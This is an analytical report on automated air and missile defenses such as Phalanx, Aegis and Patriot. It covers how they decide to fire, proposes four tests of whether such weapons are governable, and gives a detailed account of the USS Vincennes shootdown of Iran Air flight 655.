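# Does the Operational Record of Automated Air and Missile Defense Show That Such Weapons Are Governable?

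## How automated air and missile defenses decide to fire

Automated air and missile defenses detect aircraft, missiles and rockets by radar, pick out the dangerous ones, and shoot them down with missiles or rapid-fire guns. Navies use them to protect ships, and armies use them to protect bases, cities and troops in the field. In their most automatic settings, they can detect a target and fire at it without anyone ordering that particular shot. The US Navy put its Phalanx gun into service in 1980 and its Aegis missile system in 1983, and the US Army fielded the Patriot missile system in 1984.

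Automated air and missile defenses come up in the argument over newer weapons because they have been in service so long. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Phalanx and Aegis among the weapons with autonomous functions that states have fielded for decades. Some people go further and argue that this long service shows autonomy in weapons is familiar and manageable, so it needs no new rules. Others answer that these same systems have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Either claim is hard to judge without knowing which parts of an engagement people carry out and which the system does.

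These systems are common. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found air defense systems in at least 89 countries, a figure that Bode and Watts (2021) still used in *Meaning-less Human Control*. The most widespread type is the close-in weapon system, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that defends a ship or base in the last seconds before impact. Bode and Watts cite an estimate of 2,000 of these in more than 45 countries. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, puts Phalanx alone at about 900 units in 22 navies by February 2007. Aegis is installed on nearly all the major surface warships of the US Navy and on some allied ships, according to The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. These figures measure ownership, not how often crews run the weapons in automatic mode.

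### From radar contact to launch

Every engagement starts with a radar echo. Older air defenses needed several radars to search for targets, track them and guide missiles. One Patriot radar does work that took nine radars in other systems, according to the U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual. The Aegis radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). At this stage, people do little beyond setting up the radar and keeping it running.

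The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, which is the system's record of a detected object's position, speed, height and assigned number. On many ships, the track also includes evidence from other sources. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes one Navy system that merges radar detections with intercepted radio emissions and coded identification signals. From then on, the crew works with the track, which appears on a screen as a symbol and some numbers, and usually never sees the aircraft itself. Radar interference can also create a track when no object is there.

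Two questions about the track come next, and they are worth keeping separate. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) phrases them as "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

The computer classifies an object by its speed, height and path, sorting it into a category such as airplane, cruise missile or ballistic missile. Patriot does this automatically. An operator can look at the same data and disagree, if there is time and the operator knows what a misclassification would look like, such as an aircraft labeled as a missile.

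Identification labels the track as friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. The label is based on the object's position, speed and signals, and on whether it answers a coded challenge. The system may also compare its position with the known flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft. Either the computer or the crew can assign the label, depending on the mode. People matter more here than at any earlier point because they may have information that the computer lacks, such as when an allied patrol is due back. Misidentification is an error about whose the object is, as when the crew correctly recognizes an aircraft but mistakes an ally's for an enemy's.

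The two errors need different fixes. A better system of coded replies will prevent some misidentifications, but it will help much less when the computer has already labeled an aircraft a missile, because no one waits for a reply from a missile.

Once there is a hostile track, the computer works out where an interceptor could meet it and which launcher or gun should fire. If there are several threats, it also ranks them by rules that people entered beforehand. The operating mode matters most at the next step, the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement and fires only if a person authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. The operator may see the same information on the same screen in both modes, but if the operator hesitates, the system fires only in automatic mode.

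The person who hesitates does not have to be beside the launcher, and a shot can depend on two crews understanding each other. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a U.S. Army manual chapter, describes a control station for each battery and a separate battalion shelter, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles and communicate with the batteries by data link and voice.

Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. The system's computer steers the missile close to the target and keeps a two-way data link with it until the end of the flight. A gun crew can cease fire but cannot recall rounds already fired.

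### Why a missing reply proves little

The coded challenge in the identification step is called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radio transmitter on the ground or a ship sends a question in code, and a device on the aircraft, called a transponder, automatically sends back an answer.

The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for air defense crews, describes how this works on a device connected to the weapon. The device first sends a challenge in Mode 4, an encrypted military code. A correct answer produces a tone that means "friend". If no correct answer arrives, the device switches to Mode 3, a simpler code that airliners also use, and tries again. An answer to that produces a different tone, and means only "possible friend". If the second reply is wrong or missing too, the operator hears a string of short beeps, and the meaning of those beeps is "unknown". Nowhere in the sequence is there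 a tone for "enemy". (Hearing no tone at all means that the equipment is broken or unplugged.)

A correct encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy should not have the code. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off or entered yesterday's code, or the interrogating equipment may be faulty. An airliner has no military code to send, so IFF can at best identify it as a "possible friend".

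Suppose, for illustration, that 100 aircraft pass through a ship's radar coverage in a day. Two are hostile, and neither answers the ship's identification query correctly. If 5 percent of the other 98 also fail to answer correctly, about five of the seven aircraft that fail are harmless.

Crews cannot always leave an unresponsive contact as unknown, though, because they may not have time to investigate it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 US Navy training manual that recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact, since the IFF equipment may be faulty. But if time is short and no correct response comes, according to the manual, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

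### Three systems, three places for the human decision

Operators control what Aegis does automatically through what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which set automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions, according to the training text *Fire Control Systems*. A ship's captain can have the crew activate some statements and leave others off. In the list given by Kahn and colleagues, one statement makes the system send IFF challenges to everything in a chosen area. Another assigns identities to tracks, and a third, Drop-Track, removes false tracks such as weather clutter from the display. Under Auto SM (for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor), the computer picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must fire by hand. Only Auto-Special makes the system fire automatically at any threat within the set limits unless someone halts it.

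A firing rule of this last kind might cover any track coming from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height, with no friendly reply. (This example is invented because real rules are secret.) Much of the human judgment in such an engagement takes place hours or days earlier, when the captain approves these limits. The quality of that judgment depends on how well the captain guesses what else might fly through that airspace.

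Patriot is simpler. Its crews choose between automatic and manual identification, and separately between automatic and semi-automatic engagement. Hawley writes that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot is a modest step beyond the older Hawk missile system, and the operator still makes the decisions. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles.

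Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake, and in such an attack almost any risk of error would have seemed worth taking. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, among airliners and friendly jets. Early studies that Hawley took part in found its automatic logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised leaving the automatic mode off. Hawley's main complaint is that this mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement already under way.

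The Army turned to automatic engagement because of ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to hit them, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Kahn and colleagues report that official Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

A single Phalanx mount on the deck holds the radars, the computer and a six-barreled 20 mm gun. NavWeaps lists its functions as search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, kill assessment and ceasing fire. The list does not include identification. Early mounts had a crew of three, while later ones may have only one person at a monitoring station, plus others to reload. The Navy text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* describes the gun as essentially stand-alone, with an automatic and a manual mode for use against air targets. Its designers wanted a last line of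 defense against missiles that had slipped past everything else, and at that range there is little time to deliberate. Automatic fire is still optional. In a 2014 statement to the British Parliament, reproduced by Bode and Watts, Lord Astor of Hever said that a person had to authorize the firing of Phalanx in UK service.

### How many seconds a person has

The case for automatic modes is that human operators may have too little time to respond, and rough arithmetic shows where that case is strong. The speeds, radar distances and computer delays below are illustrative assumptions, while the Phalanx distances are from NavWeaps.

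The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) places the Scud, a ballistic missile, among missiles with ranges of 200 to 900 kilometers. After its rocket burns out, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the earth, the lowest launch speed that will carry it a distance *R* is √(*gR*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For 300 kilometers, that speed is about 1,700 meters per second, and the flight takes roughly four minutes from launch to impact.

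A Patriot crew has only the last part of those four minutes. Suppose the radar detects the missile 100 kilometers away and the crew wants to hit it at least 20 kilometers away. The missile covers the 80 kilometers between those points in 47 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second needs 20 seconds to reach the meeting point, so it must launch within 27 seconds of detection. If the computer takes seven seconds to form and classify the track, the crew has 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

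An aircraft that starts at the same 100 kilometers and flies toward the battery at 250 meters per second takes 320 seconds to come within 20 kilometers. After the same deductions, the crew has nearly five minutes.

A sea-skimming missile flies just above the waves to stay below a ship's radar horizon. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun ranks threats at about 9,100 meters and opens fire at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 meters per second would cover the distance between those two points in 18 seconds and reach the ship 12 seconds later. A missile three times as fast would cover the same distance in six seconds.

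| Target | Assumed speed | Time for a human decision | What fits into that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 250 m/s | Nearly 5 minutes | Repeated IFF challenges, radio warnings, a check of airline schedules, a call to headquarters |
| Ballistic missile | 1,700 m/s | About 20 seconds | Reading the computer's classification, checking one or two other facts, approving or stopping |
| Sea-skimming missile, close in | 300 m/s | About 18 seconds, or 6 for a very fast missile | Stopping the gun, if someone is already watching and already doubtful |

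These figures depend on the assumptions behind them. If the radar detects the ballistic missile at 150 kilometers, for example, the crew gains about half a minute. An aircraft still leaves the crew far more time, so the argument that engagements move too fast for human control is weak for aircraft, though it is hard to rebut for ballistic missiles. Hawley, a critic of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to run manually, and the 2002 Army guidance likewise describes the time for decisions as "very limited".

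Under the guidance, that short time applies once the system "has classified a target" as a ballistic missile, even if the classification is wrong. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the crew therefore has 20 seconds instead of five minutes to notice the error.

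## What would make these weapons governable

A Patriot crew with 20 seconds to catch a misclassified aircraft still has a way to stop the engagement. Whether that makes the weapon governable depends on what "governable" means. The US Defense Department officially defined the term in February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

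### The Pentagon's definition

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* says a governable AI system must do its intended job and be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". There must also be a way to "disengage or deactivate" a system in service if it shows "unintended behavior". The 2019 draft by the Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that recommended the principles, referred to "unintended harm". "Consequences" is broader because it also covers cases such as a gun firing into an empty patch of sea, which harms nobody but is not what the crew wanted. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center at the time, also said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves.

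The 2020 definition has no time limit, which is a serious gap for air defense. Against a very fast missile, a Phalanx crew may have about six seconds to stop the gun. A cease-fire control that takes ten seconds to reach would meet the definition but be too slow in that case. The definition also doesn't specify whether the machine or the crew should notice the problem, or what anyone must do after switching the system off.

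The principle's standing in 2026 is unclear. The Pentagon now keeps the announcement in a "historical collection" and warns that some of the information may be outdated. Its January 2026 AI strategy does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), although the article reports no formal repeal of the principles. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That list does not include "governable", and the nearest term is "controllability", meaning the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary.

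Senator Adam Schiff seems to have expected the principles to change. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), refers to them "as in effect on January 1, 2025" and would require the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. Most likely, the department never formally withdrew the principle but no longer relies on it much.

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the defense secretary, writes that the directive is meant to ensure that these weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to terminate their use, and resist enemy manipulation. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to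 have published a new version.

### Four tests

In this report, a weapon is governable if people can keep it within set limits, stop it in time, correct it after a failure, and hold someone answerable for what it did. These four tests are working definitions for judging air and missile defenses, and they make the Pentagon's idea of governability specific enough to check against an accident. No law or directive sets them out in this form, and someone else could reasonably define them differently.

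A weapon is bounded if it engages only the kinds of target its users intended, where and when they intended. Suppose a ship's captain approves the kind of firing rule described earlier, for fast, low tracks that give no friendly reply. A business jet with a dead transponder could meet all of those conditions. If the weapon fired on the jet, it would fail the test even though the computer had followed its instructions exactly, because the captain never meant to shoot at business jets. Schiff's bill has a similar standard and would require weapons to keep to a set time, area and group of targets, "consistent with commander and human operator intentions".

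A weapon is stoppable if the crew can notice a wrong engagement and halt it in the time available. Noticing may well be the harder part, since a working switch does not help an operator who believes a false label on the screen. The draft rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 cover both parts. They would require a method of intervention or termination and adequate monitoring data for the people in control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

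One might object that nobody can call back a bullet, yet nobody thinks rifles are ungovernable for that reason. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a modern equivalent, an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target and that no one can overrule after launch. He thinks people have already exercised judgment, because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched the missile.

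He has a point about weapons that a person fires at a particular moment for a particular purpose, because that person can stop the attack by not firing. But a Phalanx in automatic mode may pick its target hours after anyone last made a decision, so the crew needs a chance to step in after it has picked one. Requiring that chance makes the test stricter than the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person can meet the directive's requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

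A weapon is correctable if people find its faults, report them and repair them, and the faults do not recur. This is mostly a test of the military and the manufacturer, and an army fails it if it announces a repair and then loses another aircraft to the same fault. The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Recording near misses matters a great deal when accidents are rare. If a battery misidentifies an airliner as a missile and the operator happens to hold fire, the army can learn almost as much from a record of the error as it would from a shootdown.

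Finally, a weapon is answerable if its failures have consequences for an identifiable person or body with authority over it. Punishing a junior operator for trusting a label would not be enough if senior officers had trained that operator to trust it. Schiff's bill would have the Pentagon identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. That would establish in advance who should explain a failure, but only an actual accident can show whether anyone demands an explanation and whether anyone faces consequences.

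A weapon must pass all four tests to be governable, and it may pass them in one setting but not in another. A Patriot crew that could easily stop a wrong engagement in semi-automatic mode might be too late in automatic mode. So the tests apply to a weapon together with its mode, its crew and the organization behind it. A weapon can kill the wrong people and still be governable if the crew had a real chance to prevent it and the military fixed the cause.

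### Why a reliable weapon may not be governable

Suppose a navy that has 1,000 engagements a year is choosing between two hypothetical guns. The sealed gun picks a wrong target once in a million engagements, but nobody can stop it once it is on, so it will hit something it should not about once in a thousand years. The jumpy gun picks a wrong target once in ten engagements, or about 100 times a year, but its crew always stops it before it fires at one.

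The sealed gun is far more reliable than the jumpy gun. The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and the sealed gun does that very well. But its crews cannot stop it, so it is not governable. Suppose a new airline route opens across the fleet's patrol area, and the sealed gun's error rate rises to one in 100. The gun now hits ten wrong targets a year. The admirals can withdraw it from service, but only after someone has worked out what is going wrong. If the jumpy gun's error rate doubles on the same route, its crews stop it twice as often.

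That assumes the crews stop the jumpy gun every time. If they catch 99 errors out of 100, it hits one wrong target a year, a thousand times as many as the sealed gun did before the airline route opened. A navy that expected its surroundings to stay the same could sensibly buy the sealed gun. Governability is one of several things to want from a weapon, and the more governable weapon may kill more people.

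Governability does not guarantee a good defense either, since a gun that stays switched off is very easy to govern but protects no one. A gun is effective if it destroys the missiles coming at the ship, and a crew worn out by the jumpy gun's false alarms might halt a correct engagement and let a missile through.

Whether an attack is lawful is a separate question from whether the weapon can be controlled. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, among other duties. A commander who orders the jumpy gun to fire on a passenger ferry commits a crime despite having complete control of the weapon. A captain who shoots down an airliner after an honest and reasonable mistake may have broken no law, even if no crew could have stopped the weapon in time.

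People often argue about reliability when governability is also at stake. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". Even if a better model met that objection, the navy in the example might still be unable to stop the gun. Horowitz's reassurance is also mainly about reliability. He writes that weapons that meet current policy will work as intended and go wrong no more often than any other weapon.

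### The "nothing new" argument, step by step

The "nothing new" argument usually comes up in passing, as a remark about Phalanx or Aegis. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated air and missile defenses have selected and engaged targets for decades.
2. They have done so with few accidents.
3. Few accidents show that these weapons are governed.
4. Newer autonomous weapons are similar in the ways that matter.
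5. So newer autonomous weapons need no new rules.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, comes closest to making this argument. He treats Phalanx as an existing autonomous weapon and writes that it has been "used safely for decades", including recently in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. He adds that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic mode when there are too many threats to handle by hand.

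Something like the third premise already shapes American policy. The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary reviews that every weapon gets. Weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt. Horowitz says this is because the ordinary reviews are enough to ensure their safety, and he notes in the same sentence that such weapons have existed for decades.

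He stops short of that conclusion, though. He thinks autonomy is easiest to manage on a "cleaner" battlefield, such as one where the targets are enemy ships or planes. An autonomous tank would be much harder to build and test because of the variety of things it could encounter, and he expects that it would need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission. He also wants to keep the extra reviews for weapons that are not purely defensive, although he thinks they add little because their requirements restate what any weapon must already meet.

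Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, reads the same history differently. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, was an autonomy analyst on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. He agrees that American defensive systems have used lethal force autonomously for decades, but he concludes from their record that "safeguards are required" to reduce the risk of civilian deaths, friendly fire, premature attacks and accidental escalation. His position is still close to the argument's conclusion, because he thinks existing weapons reviews are adequate, with minor changes as the technology develops. He also warns that if officials do not revisit their guidance as new technology arrives, inadequate safeguards could lead to unintended engagements.

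Hall's reading points to a weakness in the argument. If the older weapons are governed because of rules, such as limits on when crews may use automatic mode, then their record is evidence for having rules. The conclusion follows only if the existing rules also cover the newer weapons and work as well for them.

Other critics accept that these weapons have long chosen and attacked targets, and find that alarming. Bode and Watts argue that over decades of using them, militaries have come to treat a shrinking human role as normal. They think this long history makes the problem worse, because militaries have been lowering the standard in practice while diplomats were still debating what it should be.

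Some people who say little about the older weapons also oppose the conclusion. Human Rights Watch (2023) credits the Pentagon with being serious about having a policy, but calls the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Gallego fears that a hurried revision will lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The Senate committee wants to write requirements for supervision, termination and record-keeping into law, but its draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

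### What evidence bears on each premise

The first premise depends partly on a definition. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. By that standard, the Phalanx has been autonomous in automatic mode since 1980, even when someone is standing by to stop it. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode does not qualify, because a person must authorize each engagement. The relevant evidence is therefore which modes crews used and for how long. Technical manuals and counts of the countries that own the weapons do not settle whether the premise is true.

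To claim that accidents have been few, one needs a list of them and some idea of how much the weapons were used. The list includes the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, Patriot batteries shooting down allied and American jets in 2003, and several mishaps with close-in guns. The amount of use is harder to establish, because a gun can spend 20 years in manual mode on a ship that nobody attacks and provide almost no evidence about automatic fire.

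The four tests matter most when someone infers from a small number of accidents that the weapons are governed. A clean record could mean that crews kept catching errors, but it could also mean that the weapon was very reliable, like the sealed gun, or that there was rarely anything harmless nearby to hit. How much a few accidents can prove is partly a statistical question. The rest of the evidence comes from investigators, who recorded what the operators saw, how long they had, whether anyone tried to stop the engagement, whether the military had known about the fault, and who took the blame.

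How closely automated air and missile defenses resemble newer weapons depends on their targets, surroundings and software. Calling both "autonomous" doesn't establish a resemblance, because the Pentagon's definition covers both a gun that fires at fast objects near a ship and a tank that searches a town for other tanks to attack.

Whether new rules are needed depends on what the existing rules require and whether anyone has the means to enforce them. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons perform as expected in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

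## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis computers recorded the radar data and many of the crew's button presses, so investigators could compare these records with what people remembered. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Fogarty worked for US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the ships he was investigating, so his opinions about blame deserve more caution than his timeline, which rests largely on the recorded data.

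Accounts give different takeoff times for the airliner because they use different time zones. The Navy logged the takeoff at 06:47 Greenwich Mean Time, which was 10:17 in Iran. A takeoff time of 9:47 fits a time zone three hours ahead of Greenwich, such as that of Bahrain, where the American flagship was in port. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, seems to use a time zone four hours ahead and puts the shootdown at 10:54. The times that follow are in Iranian local time.

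### The gunfight

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The US Navy began escorting tankers in 1987. That May, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake. Under new rules issued afterward, captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Shortly before 3 July 1988, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. American ships had a standing order to label every track that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

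*Vincennes* had never been in combat before that day. At 9:45 that morning, Iranian gunboats fired on its helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* went after the gunboats and opened fire at 10:13, and during the fight *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of its two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, the room where the crew ran the weapons.

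The captain, Will Rogers, had also reassigned jobs in that room. He seated his most trusted air defense officer beside him to advise him and handle radio reports to the flagship. He gave the job of coordinating the ship's own air defense to a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for it. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, later wrote that this change "denied a double check" on what the operators were reporting.

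### Seven minutes

The radar picked up the airliner at 10:17, just after takeoff and 47 nautical miles away. An operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy", as the order required. Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode 3, which airliners use. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule on his console but found no match. Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 that Sunday but had left 27 minutes late.

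The supervisor then made the mistake that led to the unknown aircraft being identified as an F-14. He had a separate instrument for reading transponder replies, which picked them up only from a distance that the operator set by hand. According to the US Department of Defense, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew toward the ship, but the instrument remained set to the area near the runway. It picked up a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

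Fogarty's team thought the Mode 2 reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The airliner could not have sent it, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment.

At 10:20 the supervisor announced over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was a possible F-14. The tactical information coordinator, who was tracking contacts at another console, challenged the aircraft again and got only the Mode 3 reply. The main Aegis computer never stored a Mode 2 reply for this track. Another operator nevertheless tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain and his adviser.

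At 10:21 the adviser told the flagship that *Vincennes* would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The admiral aboard the flagship agreed but told *Vincennes* to warn the aircraft first. Around this time an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

American ships sent nine warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. Some of the military warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". On the civilian frequency, *Vincennes* called an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed. It never gave the transponder code, which would have told the pilot that the ship was calling him. Only the last civilian warning, from the frigate *Sides*, included the code, and by then the airliner was about 15 miles from *Vincennes*.

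The pilot probably heard none of this. He was climbing after takeoff and talking to air traffic controllers, and Fogarty concluded that he was probably not monitoring the distress frequency. The Vincennes's crew could not easily reach those controllers either. American ships in the Gulf each had one radio for civilian frequencies, and changing its preset channels could take an hour.

The crew took the silence as a sign of hostility, and their recent experience encouraged this interpretation. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's main control center in a single week that July. So the ships were mostly challenging aircraft that already looked suspicious, and their crews had almost no experience of how airliners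 behave when challenged.

At 10:22 the airliner came within 20 miles. Rogers held his fire because the ship had not detected any radar signals from a fighter. Several operators later said they saw the altitude start to fall at around this distance, although the tapes show a steady climb. In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator used every gap on the voice circuit to report on the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The adviser told Rogers that the airliner was descending and speeding up toward the ship.

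Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Aegis was not firing automatically, so people still had to complete a series of steps at their consoles. One operator had already requested a missile guidance radar more than 20 times, but the requests failed because the inexperienced coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons. The coordinator pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The first missile launched at 10:24:22 and hit 21 seconds later, and the second hit one second after that.

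The airliner was then at 13,500 feet, climbing toward its assigned 14,000. It was well inside its 20-mile-wide airway, a little over three nautical miles from the center. At 10:49 *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14.

### What *Sides* concluded

*Sides*, a frigate without Aegis, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles northeast of *Vincennes*. One crew member read a civilian code and an altitude of 7,000 feet and judged that it was a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for this regular service. He and a colleague said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. An observer on *Sides* described people in the ship's combat information center yelling about a commercial aircraft.

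The captain of *Sides* decided that the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. According to the US Department of Defense, he considered how close the aircraft would pass to his own ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of radar signals, and past experience. Some of that reasoning would apply even to an F-14, so his decision does not prove that anyone with good data would have recognized an airliner, although people sometimes take it that way. The aircraft was also flying past *Sides* but straight at *Vincennes*, and *Sides* was not in a gunfight.

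Still, the crew of *Sides* judged the aircraft correctly with older equipment and in the same few minutes. The published timeline records no message telling *Vincennes* this. By then, *Vincennes* had orders to take tactical control of *Sides*, so the crew that misjudged the aircraft was in command.

### Why the crew thought it was descending

The false descent puzzled investigators more than anything else. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the report and called it "by far the most puzzling mistake". The recollections of three operators show how far memory and the tapes diverged:

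| Distance from *Vincennes* | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The official explanation is stress. Because the testimony did not match the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and they arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects certain events unconsciously distorts new information to match. Once the coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, he would have expected it to descend toward the ship. He also thought the officer running air defense was weak and began to take the lead himself, so others accepted his reports.

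This explanation fits the evidence fairly well. The correct altitude was on the coordinator's own console, and the investigators found no equipment fault that could have changed it. But they arrived at the explanation mostly by ruling out others, and it would fit nearly any wrong report from a frightened person. The specialists wrote only that the idea "could seem as applying". Three other people also reported a descent, and nobody established whether they reached that conclusion independently or picked it up from the coordinator.

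Fogarty also suggested a simpler mistake. As the airliner came closer, its distance fell from 15 miles to 14, 13 and 12. If the coordinator called out only those numbers, people expecting altitudes could have thought the aircraft was descending a thousand feet at a time. Some of the low altitudes that crew members recalled may also date from after the shot. One supervisor recalled 7,800 feet, which was the wrecked airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

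Another kind of explanation is the design of the displays. Rogers and his adviser sat in front of large screens that showed each track's position, course, speed and label. According to the US Department of Defense, these screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, with no arrow or rate of change, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to show "ascending" or "descending" as well.

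Leaving altitude off those screens is hard to defend, since Fogarty's own report calls it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. But the missing indicator explains only why a false report survived; something else must have started it. Crist also pointed out that the adviser had a readout in front of him. If the adviser had remembered 11,000 feet and then read 12,000, he would have known that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he trusted.

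Rogers had another explanation, involving track numbers. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474, while *Sides* reported it over a shared data link as 4131. At 10:18 the Aegis computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship, HMS *Manchester*, joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, probably from the American carrier *Forrestal*. Anyone on *Vincennes* who called up the old number would then have seen the height and speed of that jet, which was more than 100 miles away.

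An operator on *Vincennes* did select 4474 at least once, for five seconds at 10:22, when that aircraft was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Those figures are close to some that the crew wrongly attributed to the Iranian airliner. One operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was at 8,400. Others remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's report afterward gave 445, but the airliner was flying at about 380.

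Dotterway, an Air Force captain writing a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections and interviewed Rogers. She found support for his argument about the track number and a second aircraft. She considered the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart the most important one, and thought stress mattered less than the Navy had said.

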